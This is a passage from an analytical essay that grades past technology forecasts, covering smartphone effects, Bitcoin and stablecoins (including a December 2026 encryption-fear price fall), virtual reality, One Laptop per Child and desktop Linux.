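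Selection bias affects these cases too, because they are famous for the products' later success. People who laughed at the Newton's handwriting recognition were also judging a feature, and they were right. The three threads can show that technical users sometimes fail to predict a success, but not how often this happens.

On the eve of 2010, the internet entrepreneur Sam Lessin published forecasts for 2020, and he graded them five years later in Slow Ventures' *My 2020 Predictions* (2015). He had correctly expected phones to replace digital cameras. But he had thought he would do only a quarter of his typing and tapping on a touchscreen, and he had not mentioned mobile apps, although the App Store had been open for 18 months. He had thought of the store as a place to buy games and other trivial things. General Magic had drawn a street of shops selling new programs more than 15 years earlier.

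### Owners and effects

The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reported in 2023 that 4.3 billion people, or 54% of the world's population, owned a smartphone. At the end of 2024 it counted 4.7 billion people who used the internet on their own mobile device. For many of them, the phone is their only computer.

Weiser foresaw one large effect, the loss of privacy. He warned that bosses, overzealous officials and "even marketing firms" could use computers to track where people were. In 2019 *The New York Times* obtained a file of more than 50 billion location readings that a company had gathered through ordinary apps on the phones of over 12 million Americans. Reporters could identify individuals and trace them to their homes. Weiser had hoped that encryption, if engineers built it in from the start, would give people more privacy than before. Encryption now protects most messages,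 but it doesn't stop an app's owner from selling the data.

Hardly anyone foresaw how much of the day people would spend looking at their smartphones. Weiser thought computers would fade into the background and computer addicts would become rare. Porat came closest to predicting this when he told his engineers to make something people couldn't live without, but he meant it as a standard of quality. In Pew's surveys, the share of American teenagers who said they were online almost constantly rose from 24% in 2014–15 to 46% in 2024. Researchers still dispute how much harm this does.

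### Verdict

Companies built the pocket computer, and more than half of humanity now owns one. The forecasts of adoption were right but early, by about eleven years for Gates and twenty for Sculley, and Kay's tablet arrived 28 years later than the ten-year rule implied. Forecasters predicted uses unusually well. Gates and Porat listed messages, maps, money, photographs and games, although Kay's hope that children would program their own machines mostly failed. On social effects, Weiser was right about surveillance but wrong about attention. Several of these people described the product correctly but lost money on it because the screens, batteries and networks it needed were not yet good or cheap enough.

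## Cryptocurrency

Chris Dixon included Bitcoin in his 2013 list of weekend hobbies, and it made some of the hobbyists rich. Someone who bought a bitcoin for a dollar in 2011 could later sell it for tens of thousands, whereas people who admired the Newton in 1993 gained nothing when others bought smartphones. Enthusiasts had forecast several things about Bitcoin, and its price is evidence only about the forecast that it would become more valuable. Many of them still treat their gains as proof that they were right.

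Bitcoin is a list of payments, copied across thousands of computers instead of kept by a bank or government. Each coin is an entry on the list under a public number, and whoever knows the matching secret number can sign the coin over to someone else. About every ten minutes, one computer adds a new batch of payments, called a block. Computers compete for this job by making enormous numbers of guesses to solve a puzzle, which uses a lot of electricity, and the winner receives new coins. If two versions of the list exist, everyone follows the one that took more computing to produce, so a cheat trying to spend the same coin twice would have to out-compute the rest of the network. The reward halves every four years, which limits the total to 21 million coins.

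Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published Bitcoin's design in late 2008 and released the software in January 2009. Most of the parts were old. In *The Gaslit Asset Class*, David Rosenthal (2025), a retired Silicon Valley engineer, traces the puzzles to a 1992 paper and the chained records to a 1991 patent, and regards the rule for choosing between versions as Nakamoto's only major innovation. Five years before Nakamoto's paper, Rosenthal had helped to build an archive for libraries that used similar puzzles. He had the background of an early enthusiast but became one of Bitcoin's most detailed critics.

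### What enthusiasts forecast

Enthusiasts predicted that encryption would free money from states and banks, that people would use Bitcoin for everyday payments, that each coin would become very valuable, and that the same technology would become a new base for the web.

The political forecast is older than Bitcoin. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, Timothy May, a physicist who had retired early from Intel, predicted that encryption would let people trade and sign contracts without ever learning each other's names. He wrote that this would "alter completely" the ability of governments to tax and regulate. He expected computers to become fast enough within ten years to make the idea affordable and "essentially unstoppable". May later dated the text to mid-1988, which put his deadline at 1998. He acknowledged that he expected tax evaders, drug dealers and even people arranging assassinations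 to use the technology.

Nakamoto's forecast about payments was more modest. In *Bitcoin v0.1 released* (2009), Nakamoto would be surprised if people were not using electronic currency "in some way" ten years later. It might start with reward points, donations, money inside games, or small payments to adult sites. A famous person with too much email could charge strangers to send a message. Eventually, paying a website a few cents might be as easy as buying a snack from a machine. A year later, Nakamoto made the larger claim that by 2030 Bitcoin would have either a very large number of transactions or none. Gavin Andresen, who took over as lead developer, thought Bitcoin might instead survive as a niche way of storing wealth, according to Daily Hodl's *Satoshi Nakamoto's Big Bitcoin Prediction Could Prove to Be Wrong* (2020).

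Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the first transaction with Nakamoto, calculated what a coin might be worth if Bitcoin became the world's dominant payment system. In Finney and Nakamoto's *Bitcoin v0.1 released*, he assumed that all the coins together would be worth as much as all household wealth, which he put at $100 trillion to $300 trillion. With 20 million coins, each would be worth about $10 million. At the time, a coin cost a few cents of computer time to produce, so the payoff would be about 100 million to one. Finney called this an amusing thought experiment. Its weakness is that it treats money as equal to wealth. The dollar is the dominant currency in the United States, but Americans' cash and bank deposits are worth far less than their houses, shares and pensions, so his $10 million was closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

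In The New York Times' *Why Bitcoin Matters* (2014), Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen compared Bitcoin in 2014 to personal computers in 1975 and the internet in 1993, and pointed out that nerds were spending their nights and weekends on it. This was the weekend rule of Dixon, who worked at Andreessen's firm. According to Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen On Why Bitcoin Matters (And A Critique)* (2014), Andreessen expected Bitcoin to eliminate fraud, fix international money transfers and help people who had no bank account. The journalist Glenn Fleishman wrote a critique of the essay.

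Dixon made the forecast about the web in a 2021 essay and then in his 2024 book *Read Write Own*. He argued that the early web let people read and social media let them write, but that a few companies own the services and can change the terms whenever they like. He thought tokens, tradeable units on a shared ledger like Bitcoin's, could instead give users and developers a stake in a service and a say in how it ran. Supporters call this web3.

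### LessWrong and the 91-cent coin

LessWrong is a forum for people who want to reason better, many of them programmers. Its members heard about Bitcoin very early. Finney posted there, as did Wei Dai, one of the first people Nakamoto contacted. The blogger Scott Alexander later reviewed how well members had used this advantage.

*A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (Alexander, 2018) reports that the first LessWrong post about Bitcoin appeared in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, thought a coin could someday be worth $10,000 or more. He quoted another blogger who recommended buying up to ten coins even if success was very unlikely. Commenters raised sensible objections, including that anyone could start a rival currency. The discussion died down after about a hundred comments.

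Alexander agreed with the posts and looked up how to buy some, but gave up because the instructions looked technical. In 2016 he told his father to buy ether, the currency of a rival network called Ethereum. His father made a hundred times his money, but Alexander never got round to buying any.

He surveyed his blog's readers on how much they had made from cryptocurrency by December 2017. Of the respondents who had come to the blog from LessWrong, 15% had made more than $1,000 and 3% more than $100,000. Of all respondents, 9% had made more than $1,000. He concluded that LessWrong had recognised the opportunity but mostly failed to act on it, and gave the forum a C and himself an F.

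The survey makes the results look somewhat better than they were. Readers chose whether to answer and reported their own gains, and the figures do not show how many had lost money. December 2017 was also the top of a boom, and bitcoin fell by about four-fifths over the following year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied that people should learn very little from the episode. Plenty of professionals look for profitable investments full time, and nearly all of them had ignored Bitcoin too. He also suspected Alexander of hindsight. In 2011 nobody could see a straight path from $1 to the price of 2018, and an owner would have had many reasonable occasions to sell on the way. Most of all, Yudkowsky could not think of a general rule that would have told him to buy bitcoin without also telling him to buy many worthless things. A person who followed such a rule might have lost money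 on several other supposed 5,000-fold gains and given up before hearing of Bitcoin. (His own research institute still did well out of it, since about half of its funding in 2017 came from donations of cryptocurrency.)

### Why a good bet is not a good forecast

In early 2011, $10 bought about 11 bitcoins. They were worth about $127,000 when Alexander wrote his review, and nearly $1.4 million on 6 October 2025, when the price reached a record $126,080 (Faisal, 2026, *Bitcoin Plunges Below $42,000*). In early December 2026, at $42,000 each, they were worth about $460,000. Even after that fall, the price had roughly doubled every year on average for almost sixteen years.

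Buying Bitcoin could make sense even to someone who expected it to fail. At a price of 91 cents, a coin that would be worth $10,000 if Bitcoin succeeded and nothing if it failed would be a break-even bet if the chance of success were about 1 in 11,000. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 should have valued the coin at $10, eleven times its price. Finney made the same argument when he asked whether the odds against success were really 100 million to one.

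This also answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. A 46,000-fold gain would pay for 46,000 failed bets of the same size, so a follower of the rule could have afforded to be wrong almost every time. But he is right that such a person would have needed unusual persistence, and they would also have needed to keep the coins safe. Mt. Gox, the exchange that handled most bitcoin trading in its early years, lost hundreds of thousands of its customers' coins and went bankrupt in 2014. Rosenthal cites an estimate that about 20% of all bitcoins are in accounts whose owners have lost the secret number.

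We can learn little from the payoff about how well the buyers had forecast. Suppose three people each bought a coin for 91 cents. One was certain that Bitcoin would replace the dollar, one gave it a 1-in-1,000 chance, and one had picked it at random from a list of odd investments. All three made the same profit, so we cannot use it to tell which of them understood Bitcoin. We would need to look at thousands of the second buyer's other long shots to test whether their estimates were well calibrated.

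The reasoning behind the number was also wrong. Gwern thought a coin would reach $10,000 only if Bitcoin became the world's currency, but it passed that price in November 2017 without becoming any country's currency. Alexander noticed this and still gave Gwern some credit for weighing the best-case gain against its probability and correctly concluding that the coin was too cheap. That is a fair defence of Gwern as an investor, but his forecast would not have helped a school or a government that wanted to know how people would pay for things in 2017.

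### Whether people pay with it

Nakamoto understood one difficulty with everyday payments by July 2010, when a user asked how a snack machine could take bitcoin. A payment is reasonably safe from reversal only after six blocks, or about an hour, which is too long to wait at a snack machine. Rosenthal quotes the reply, in which Nakamoto suggested that a payment company could check transactions well enough in about ten seconds. That would solve the problem, but customers would again have to rely on a company, which Bitcoin was supposed to make unnecessary.

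The Bitcoin network is also limited to about seven transactions a second. At that rate, if everyone on earth took turns, each person could make one payment about every 37 years. Later systems such as Lightning group many small payments together and record only the totals on Bitcoin's ledger, but few people use them.

El Salvador gave Bitcoin about as favourable a test as it was likely to get. In September 2021 it made bitcoin legal tender, required businesses to accept it, and offered $30 in bitcoin to every adult who downloaded a government payment app. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households in person in early 2022. Most people who had downloaded the app did so for the $30, and over 60% of them made no further transactions after spending it. About one in five businesses accepted bitcoin, despite the law. Those who used it tended to be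 young, educated men with bank accounts, although Andreessen had expected Bitcoin to help people without bank accounts.

The test had some flaws. The app was unreliable at first, and El Salvador already used the US dollar, so its people needed a new currency less than people in a country with high inflation do. But bitcoin also had two advantages there that few new products have, a law that made shops accept it and a cash bonus for every user. In January 2025 the legislature made acceptance voluntary and ended the payment of taxes in bitcoin, to meet the conditions of a $1.4 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund.

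Few Americans use cryptocurrency for payments either. Fumiko Hayashi and Aditi Routh of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that nearly 3% of consumers used it for purchases or money transfers in 2021 and 2022, and less than 2% in 2023 and 2024. The Federal Reserve's household survey found that 8% of adults owned or used cryptocurrency in 2024, most of them as an investment.

Stablecoins are the best evidence that people want to pay with some kind of cryptocurrency. A stablecoin is a token that a company promises to exchange for a dollar and backs with bank deposits and government bonds. It is meant to stay at that price, while Bitcoin's price is too unstable for most shopping and wages. People held about $300 billion of stablecoins at the end of 2025.

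News reports often cite the total value of stablecoin transfers, which exceeded $30 trillion in 2025. Most of that is trading, with exchanges moving their own funds and automated programs buying from and selling to each other. The consultancy McKinsey and the data company Artemis tried to isolate payments for goods, services, wages and money sent home. They estimated these at about $390 billion for 2025, which is roughly 1% of the total and about twice the 2024 amount. More than half was between businesses.

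These payments partly support Nakamoto's forecast, since people do now use electronic currency in some way. But Nakamoto wanted to remove the need for a trusted company, and a stablecoin depends on the company that issues it, which can freeze a customer's coins. It also depends on the American government, whose bonds the issuer holds. The forecast of tiny web payments has failed so far. Rosenthal estimates the network's total cost at around $100 per bitcoin transaction, which is far more than a few cents, although new coins cover most of it.

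### States, banks and the web

May's prediction that governments would lose control of taxes has clearly failed. The US federal government collected about 17% of national output in taxes in 2024, about the same as in 1988. States turned out to have the same power over cryptocurrency as over the internet, because most people buy and sell it through companies with offices and bank accounts. China banned trading in 2021. The United States approved funds that let people invest in bitcoin through an ordinary stockbroker, and banks and fund managers now earn fees from these funds.

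May also expected transactions to be untraceable. Bitcoin's list of payments is public, and once an exchange has connected a person's name to one account, investigators can often follow the money to others. In 2022 the US Justice Department seized about 94,000 bitcoins, then worth $3.6 billion, that a thief had taken from an exchange six years earlier. Some other cryptocurrencies hide payments better, but far fewer people use them.

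His forecast about criminals was much better. Silk Road, an online market where people bought illegal drugs with bitcoin, opened in 2011. Since then, gangs that lock a company's files have routinely demanded cryptocurrency to unlock them. Thieves like it too, because no bank can reverse a payment. Rosenthal cites the writer Molly White's running list of cryptocurrency losses, which had passed $79 billion by September 2025.

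Web3 has so far changed little about how people use the web. Its best-known game, *Axie Infinity*, had more than two million daily players in late 2021, many of them Filipinos who earned tokens by playing and sold them to newcomers. When fewer newcomers arrived, the tokens lost nearly all their value, and the players left. In March 2022 hackers stole more than $600 million from the network the game ran on. Trading in NFTs, tokens that record who owns a digital picture or other item, fell by over 90% within two years of its peak. Some people do want social networks that no single company controls, but Bluesky, one of the more popular attempts, has attracted tens of millions of users without a token.

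### What owners say about what they own

A bitcoin owner gains when a stranger buys bitcoin, because the purchase pushes up the price of the owner's coins. Nakamoto recognised this in 2009 and suggested getting some coins "in case it catches on". If enough people thought the same way, he wrote, the prophecy would fulfil itself. Fred Moore of the Homebrew Computer Club had no similar stake in the Altair and gained nothing if a stranger bought one.

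An owner's forecast therefore also promotes the currency. The owner may be sincere, since people who believe in a currency are more likely to buy it and then have a reason to keep believing. But a listener cannot tell from the enthusiasm alone how much of it comes from knowledge and how much from the investment. An editor's note to Andreessen's essay disclosed that his firm had put just under $50 million into Bitcoin start-ups and was looking for more such investments. By 2022 the firm had raised over $7 billion for cryptocurrency funds, some of which Dixon ran while promoting web3.

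Some research suggests that people should be very skeptical of enthusiasm for particular cryptocurrencies. Kenneth Merkley and colleagues studied about 36,000 posts about them by 180 popular commentators. Prices tended to rise just after a post and then fall over the following weeks, so followers who bought and held usually lost money.

Cryptocurrency owners can also misjudge risks, even when they have strong reasons to assess them correctly. In 2021 an investor who was urging LessWrong readers to copy his trades offered to bet that the exchange FTX would not lose a substantial amount of its customers' money within a year. He argued that exchanges had been safe for many years, although Mt. Gox had failed only seven years earlier. He would have won the bet, but FTX collapsed in November 2022, after the year had ended, with at least $8 billion missing.

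Critics have interests as well. Rosenthal began his talk by saying that he had no money bet for or against cryptocurrency, but he has argued against it in public for years and would be embarrassed to be wrong.

### The fall of December 2026

The secret number that controls a bitcoin is safe only because nobody can work it out from the matching public number. Anyone who could do this could transfer other people's coins to themselves. A powerful enough quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer, could work out the secret number.

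On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to switch immediately to cryptography that quantum computers could not break. It cited recent mathematical discoveries but did not say what they were. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, supported the move. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography."

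Bitcoin fell anyway, to $50,330 on 4 December, down 15% in 48 hours, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides as AI threat to encryption worries investors* (2026). The next day it dropped below $42,000 for the first time since January 2024, according to Emirates 24|7's *Bitcoin falls below $42,000 for first time since January 2024* (2026). Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) gives its low as $40,906.74. By then it had lost about half its value in a month and two-thirds since its record high.

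Fears about encryption were only one reason for the fall in Bitcoin's price. Cabral (2026), in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*, notes that the price had been falling since a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October. Faisal reports that lenders pushed the price down further by selling the coins of investors who had borrowed to buy them. A rumour also spread that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers could match quantum ones, and the price kept falling after the company denied it.

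*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports experts saying there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that before the NSA's warning, Coinbase, a large exchange, had argued that a recent discovery by the AI company Anthropic did not affect the signatures Bitcoin uses. Cameron Winklevoss, co-founder of a rival exchange, said people were worrying about a different mathematical curve from Bitcoin's. Both were defending their own businesses. Winklevoss was right that the curves are different, but they belong to the same family, and a quantum computer that could break one could break the other.

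People selling tokens advertised as protected from quantum computers had the opposite incentive. These tokens rose sharply on the news, and one gained nearly 40% in a day.

Nakamoto considered this danger in 2010 and thought that if the old signatures weakened gradually, owners could move their coins to stronger ones. Rosenthal objects that owners who have lost their secret numbers can't move their coins. At $42,000 a coin, the 20% of bitcoins that are lost would be worth roughly $170 billion to whoever could break the signatures first. Bitcoin also has no one with the authority to order an upgrade. Geoff Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered, which halved its 2027 price forecast to $100,000, told clients that this makes Bitcoin harder to coordinate than most of its rivals. Bitcoin's last upgrade took three years.

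### The best cases for and against

Supporters can now make a better case for stablecoins than for Bitcoin. A shopkeeper in Argentina, where prices more than tripled in 2023, can keep savings in dollar stablecoins on a phone without an American bank account. A business can pay a foreign supplier on a Sunday, and the money arrives in minutes. These are real needs that banks often meet slowly and expensively, and such payments are growing fast.

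The main argument for Bitcoin is that it has lasted. It has run for almost eighteen years without an owner or a head office, and James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares said in December 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated an attack that compromised it. After losing two-thirds of its value, it was still worth more than $800 billion, and it had recovered from at least four earlier falls of more than 75%. For someone who fears that a government will seize or inflate away their savings, an asset with a fixed supply, whose key they can memorize, is worth something even if they never use it for everyday purchases.

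Rosenthal's objection is that making Bitcoin independent is very expensive and hasn't worked. Mining has large economies of scale, so a few groups do most of it. One group briefly had 51% of the computing power in 2014, enough to rewrite recent payments, and by April 2025 six groups were adding more than 95% of the blocks. Nakamoto expected something like this, and wrote within days of publishing the design that specialists with "server farms" would eventually run the network.

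Rosenthal also doubts that Bitcoin can pay for its own security. Miners earn most of their income from new coins, and that reward halves every four years. For their income to stay level, either fees must rise a great deal or the price must double between halvings, which is about 20% a year. He calculated in September 2025 that the price would need to be over $200,000 after the next halving, due in 2028, but it has since fallen a long way. If miners earn less, they will spend less on computing power, and an attack will cost less.

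His last point is that most people hold bitcoin through exchanges and funds, so they never use the technology itself. He asks, "What other transformative technology has had people desperate not to use it?" This is a little unfair, because few people run their own email server either. But email was useful whether or not a company ran it, while Bitcoin was meant to remove the need for a company. The evidence so far mostly supports him on Bitcoin as a payment system. His criticism applies less to stablecoins, which never offered independence from companies.

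### Verdict

Nakamoto built a working digital currency in 2009, eleven years after May's deadline. Most people have not adopted it. Dixon's ten years ended in March 2023. Around that time, Pew Research Center surveys found that 17% of American adults had ever invested in, traded or used cryptocurrency. By the definition used here, Bitcoin is so far a false positive, although it made many of its early backers rich.

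People use cryptocurrency mainly to save and speculate, as Andresen suspected, and they make payments mostly in stablecoins, which depend on companies and the dollar. Web3 has until 2031 to succeed under the ten-year rule, but it has started badly. The social forecasts failed, except for May's warning about crime. Bitcoin reached Gwern's figure of $10,000 within seven years, though for reasons he had not given. Finney's figure of $10 million is still about 240 times the current price.

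## Technologies that enthusiasts backed and most people did not adopt

Four of the five technologies above spread widely, but all five are famous, so a fair record should also include technologies that had similar support but did not spread.

The three technologies below are included because skilled people were very enthusiastic about them at the time. Thousands of people, many of them programmers, paid in advance for a virtual reality headset that shops did not sell. Volunteers wrote software for One Laptop per Child, and many more worked unpaid on Linux for years. Supporters of all three also made ambitious public forecasts. Because these are failures that people remember, we can't use them to estimate how often enthusiasts are wrong.

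### Virtual reality

A virtual reality (VR) headset puts a picture in front of each eye and redraws it as the wearer's head moves, so the wearer seems to be inside the scene. The computer scientist Ivan Sutherland built one in 1968. In the mid-1980s Jaron Lanier, who had programmed video games, founded VPL Research to sell headsets and hand-tracking gloves. He also popularized the term "virtual reality". He hoped people would eventually communicate by building shared worlds instead of describing things in words.

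*With attention shifting to AI smart glasses, VR faces another reality check* (2026) reports that interest in virtual reality in the early 1990s led to predictions of mainstream adoption and then faded. VPL's headset cost more than $9,000, not including the computers needed to run it. The picture was coarse and lagged behind the wearer's movements, which made some people sick. VPL failed within a few years. In 1995 Nintendo tried a cheap alternative, the Virtual Boy, which showed red-and-black 3D pictures in a viewer on a stand. Nintendo sold fewer than a million and soon dropped it.

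At that point VR looked much like the Newton, a good idea that needed better parts. The smartphone industry then made small, sharp screens and motion sensors cheap, and hobbyists took up VR with the kind of weekend enthusiasm that Dixon had in mind. Palmer Luckey, a teenager who collected old headsets, used parts like these to build new ones at his parents' home in California. John Carmack, who had programmed the game *Doom*, saw Luckey's posts on a hobbyists' forum and showed a prototype to journalists. In August 2012 Luckey's company, Oculus, asked for $250,000 on Kickstarter and received $2.4 million from about 9,500 people.

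Facebook agreed in 2014 to buy Oculus, a deal that *Fortune* says cost $3 billion. The next year *Time* put Luckey on its cover and said VR was "about to change the world". In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he wanted a billion people to use VR, but *Fortune* noted that he set no deadline. In October 2021 he renamed the company Meta after the "metaverse", a network of virtual places where people would work, shop and meet. He said he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within ten years.

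#### Sales and losses

Headsets sold best during the pandemic. The research firm IDC put the peak for virtual and augmented reality devices at 11.2 million in a year, whereas people buy more than a billion phones a year. The firm Omdia counted 7.7 million consumer VR headsets in 2023 and 6.9 million in 2024, according to ICTbusiness. For 2025, IDC projected a further drop of 42.8%, to 3.9 million, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reality Labs Cuts Add to Fears of 'VR Winter'*.

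Counterpoint Research's *Global XR AR & VR Headsets Model Shipments Tracker* found a smaller fall in 2025, of 28%. Shipments also measure what manufacturers send out rather than what customers buy, and shops had stocked up on a new Meta headset in late 2024. In *Our Renewed Focus in 2026*, Ryan (2026), a Meta executive, reported that holiday sales in 2025 matched the year before and that customers spent about as much on apps. She was trying to keep developers interested in the platform, but if her figures are right, demand was flat even though shipments fell.

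The investment bank Piper Sandler found in 2023 that 29% of the American teenagers it surveyed owned a VR device, but only 4% of those owners used it every day. Families in 1984 similarly owned home computers that they didn't use often.

Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets and smart glasses, had operating losses of $83.6 billion on revenue of $11.8 billion from 2020 to 2025, according to Outlook Respawn. In 2026 it lost another $4.03 billion in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), $4.6 billion in the second, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026), and $4.13 billion in the third, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). These losses add up to about $96 billion since the start of 2020, though counts that leave out most of that year are about $4 billion lower. Much of this money went to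 products other than VR headsets, and Outlook Respawn reports that 70% of the division's spending now goes to AI glasses and related hardware.

The metaverse did worse than the headsets. Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual meeting place, seldom had more than a few hundred thousand users a month. Since 15 June 2026 nobody has been able to build or publish new VR worlds there, and new worlds are for phones. People can still visit the old VR worlds, Sutrich reports in *Horizon Worlds is officially dead on VR*. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Mark Zuckerberg*, judged that the prediction that the metaverse would be the next chapter of the internet was far from accurate.

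In October 2026 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs". Output Lag reports that the next device, due in spring 2027, will weigh about 100 grams, a fifth as much as Meta's current headset, and cost $1,299.99. A cable will connect it to a small computer. *What Meta VR Glasses Mean for the Future of Quest* (Hayden, 2026) notes that it has a narrower field of view than the Quest and that Meta is selling it for work, communication and watching films rather than for games.

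#### Early or wrong?

Supporters reply that VR will still catch on but needs more time. Ryan repeated a company saying, "This journey is 1% finished", and the IDC analyst Ramon Llamas described the slump as growing pains. The Newton, which failed years before smartphones succeeded, is a reasonable precedent. VR headsets are much better than they were in 1990, and people use them for games and rehearsing dangerous jobs.

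But the improvements make the reply harder to defend. In 1990 supporters could blame the price, the picture and the weak computers. By 2020 Meta was selling a good headset for $299 that needed no separate computer, and sales rose for a while and then fell. Since most people still didn't buy one after those obstacles were gone, the remaining explanation may be that people don't want to cover their eyes for long at home.

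Professional forecasters have also kept postponing the growth they predict. In June 2025, IDC expected the market for headsets and display glasses to grow 87% in 2026 and pass its pandemic peak (IDC, 2025). IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* (2026) lowers that forecast to 9.5%, with the growth coming from glasses that work as a large screen for a phone or computer. IDC expects shipments of mixed reality headsets, which include the Quest 3, to fall 27.2%. The outlook is weaker partly because demand from AI companies has made memory chips expensive, Meta raised its prices in April, and inflation has left Americans with less to spend.

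Zuckerberg's forecast will be wrong if fewer than a billion people are using the metaverse by October 2031. At the beginning of 2026, IDC expected 12 million mixed reality headsets to ship in 2029, so the target looks out of reach unless phone users count. Zuckerberg said in 2021 that people would be able to enter the metaverse from phones, but a phone game with a billion players would not show that people want VR.

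A fairer test of the technology would be to sell a headset as light as the 2027 model for the price of a games console. If annual sales then passed the old peak and most owners still used the headset every week a year later, the earlier headsets came too soon. Better hardware was never the solution if owners stopped using this one too. Sales of smart glasses shouldn't count as evidence for or against VR, because most of the 7 million that EssilorLuxottica sold in 2025 had no display. People wear them to take photographs, listen to music and talk to an AI assistant.

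### One Laptop per Child

Nicholas Negroponte, whose internet forecasts were more accurate about adoption than about social effects, announced a $100 laptop for the world's poor children in January 2005. The plan was for governments to buy the laptops and give one to every pupil. He spoke of 100 million to 150 million machines by about 2008.

Negroponte's engineers built an impressive computer. It was small and sturdy, used little power, had a screen children could read in sunlight, and could connect directly to other laptops nearby. But it cost almost $190 when mass production began in late 2007. Several heads of state had shown interest in ordering a million each, but most of their governments never did. One Laptop per Child delivered roughly 3 million, about 3% of the lower target, and took many years longer than he had allowed. VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* reports that over 40 countries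 took part.

#### The trial in Peru

Peru bought more of the laptops than any other country, and its government let researchers test them. Julián Cristia and colleagues collected data from 318 rural primary schools after about 15 months and compared those that a lottery had selected to receive laptops with those it had not. The programme had raised the number of computers from about one for every eight pupils to slightly more than one per pupil, and children used them much more at school and at home.

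The researchers found no evidence of an effect on enrolment or on test scores in mathematics or language. They found some inconclusive signs that the children did better on tests of general reasoning.

Fifteen months may have been too short to show an effect, so *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) used official records to follow 531 schools for ten years. The laptops had no significant effect on academic performance, on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school, or on whether they went to university. Some evidence suggested that pupils in schools with laptops moved up through the grades more slowly. An earlier draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), had reported that fewer of them completed school, but that result is not in the published version, so it is safer to conclude that the laptops didn't help than that they did harm. Pupils got better at using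 computers, but their teachers did not and seldom used the laptops in lessons.

Peru may have carried out the idea badly. Hardly any of these schools had an internet connection and teachers got little training, so the results don't show that computers are useless in schools. But Negroponte had expected children to learn a great deal by exploring the machine themselves, and he had dismissed pilot projects as a waste of time. A programme that works only with well-trained teachers differs from the one he proposed and is much more expensive.

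Uruguay did far more to support its laptops. By 2009 it had given one to every child in its state primary schools, and it connected the schools to the internet. The economist María Lucía Yanguas compared children the right age to get a laptop with those slightly too old. The laptops did not lead to more years of education. Among those who reached university, the ones who had received laptops were less likely to choose science or technology.

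#### Why programmers expected it to work

In *The Charisma Machine* (2019), Morgan Ames, who studies the social effects of technology, traced the project's most important ideas to Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who had helped create Logo, a programming language for children. Papert thought that children could pick up mathematics by programming, much as they would French by living in France, and that schools mostly hindered this kind of learning.

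Ames argues that this convinced programmers because it matched how they remembered their own childhoods. Many had been bored at school, got hold of a computer, taken it apart or written games on it, and discovered what they were good at. They designed a laptop for a child like that, and expected most children to respond as they had. She thinks their memories also left out the help many of them had from parents who understood machines and could afford them, friends with the same hobby, and teachers who let them stay late in the computer room.

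She compared the theory with what happened in Paraguay, where a local charity ran one of the better-supported projects. Some laptops broke, and families could not easily replace parts. Many children lost interest, and those who kept using them mostly wanted music, videos and games. A few did learn to program, usually with a lot of encouragement from an adult.

Ames's explanation also fits Nelson, Brand and Kay, who hoped or expected that ordinary people would learn how computers work or write their own programs.

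Cheap small laptops did spread, but they did not transform education. In October 2007 the Taiwanese company Asus began selling the Eee PC, which cost a few hundred dollars. The first models ran Linux, as Negroponte's laptop did. Other manufacturers copied the Eee PC, and shops sold tens of millions of these "netbooks" over the next few years, mostly to people who already had a computer.

### Linux on the desktop

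Linux is the core of an operating system, the software that manages a computer's hardware and runs its programs. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, announced it in 1991 as "just a hobby". He let anyone copy and change it, and programmers around the world improved it without pay. By the late 1990s they had added windows, menus and office programs, and many enthusiasts expected Linux to replace Microsoft Windows on ordinary computers. Enthusiasts have since announced "the year of the Linux desktop" so often that the phrase is now a joke.

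Eric Raymond and Rob Landley made a more careful argument in *World Domination 201* (2006). They noticed that the dominant operating system tended to change when computers moved to processors that could handle more memory, and they expected the move then under way to finish by the end of 2008. They thought whichever system was ahead by then would probably keep its lead for decades, so Linux's supporters had about two years to improve its drivers, make it play common video formats and persuade manufacturers to install it. They were right that the new processors would take over, but Windows remained the dominant system.

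Mark Shuttleworth, a South African entrepreneur, had more money to spend on getting people to use Linux. In 2004 he launched Ubuntu, a version of Linux that was much easier to install. The first fault on its public list was Microsoft's majority share of the market. In 2011 he set a target of 200 million Ubuntu users by 2015, but that year it had only tens of millions.

StatCounter, which estimates market share from visits to websites, first put Linux above 4% of the world's desktop and laptop computers in February 2024. In the United States, it passed 5% in June 2025. Linux is free, reliable and safe from many viruses, as its users say. But most people use whatever system came with their computer, and many need a program that runs only on Windows or a Mac.

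For several months, netbooks avoided the first of these problems because they came with Linux already installed. Microsoft responded by offering manufacturers an old version of Windows cheaply, and within about two years most netbooks ran that instead. Few shoppers asked for Linux once they had a choice. MSI, one of the manufacturers, said that customers returned its Linux netbooks about four times as often as its Windows ones. Dell later reported no such difference, so the fault may have been in MSI's software rather than in Linux.

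#### Servers and phones

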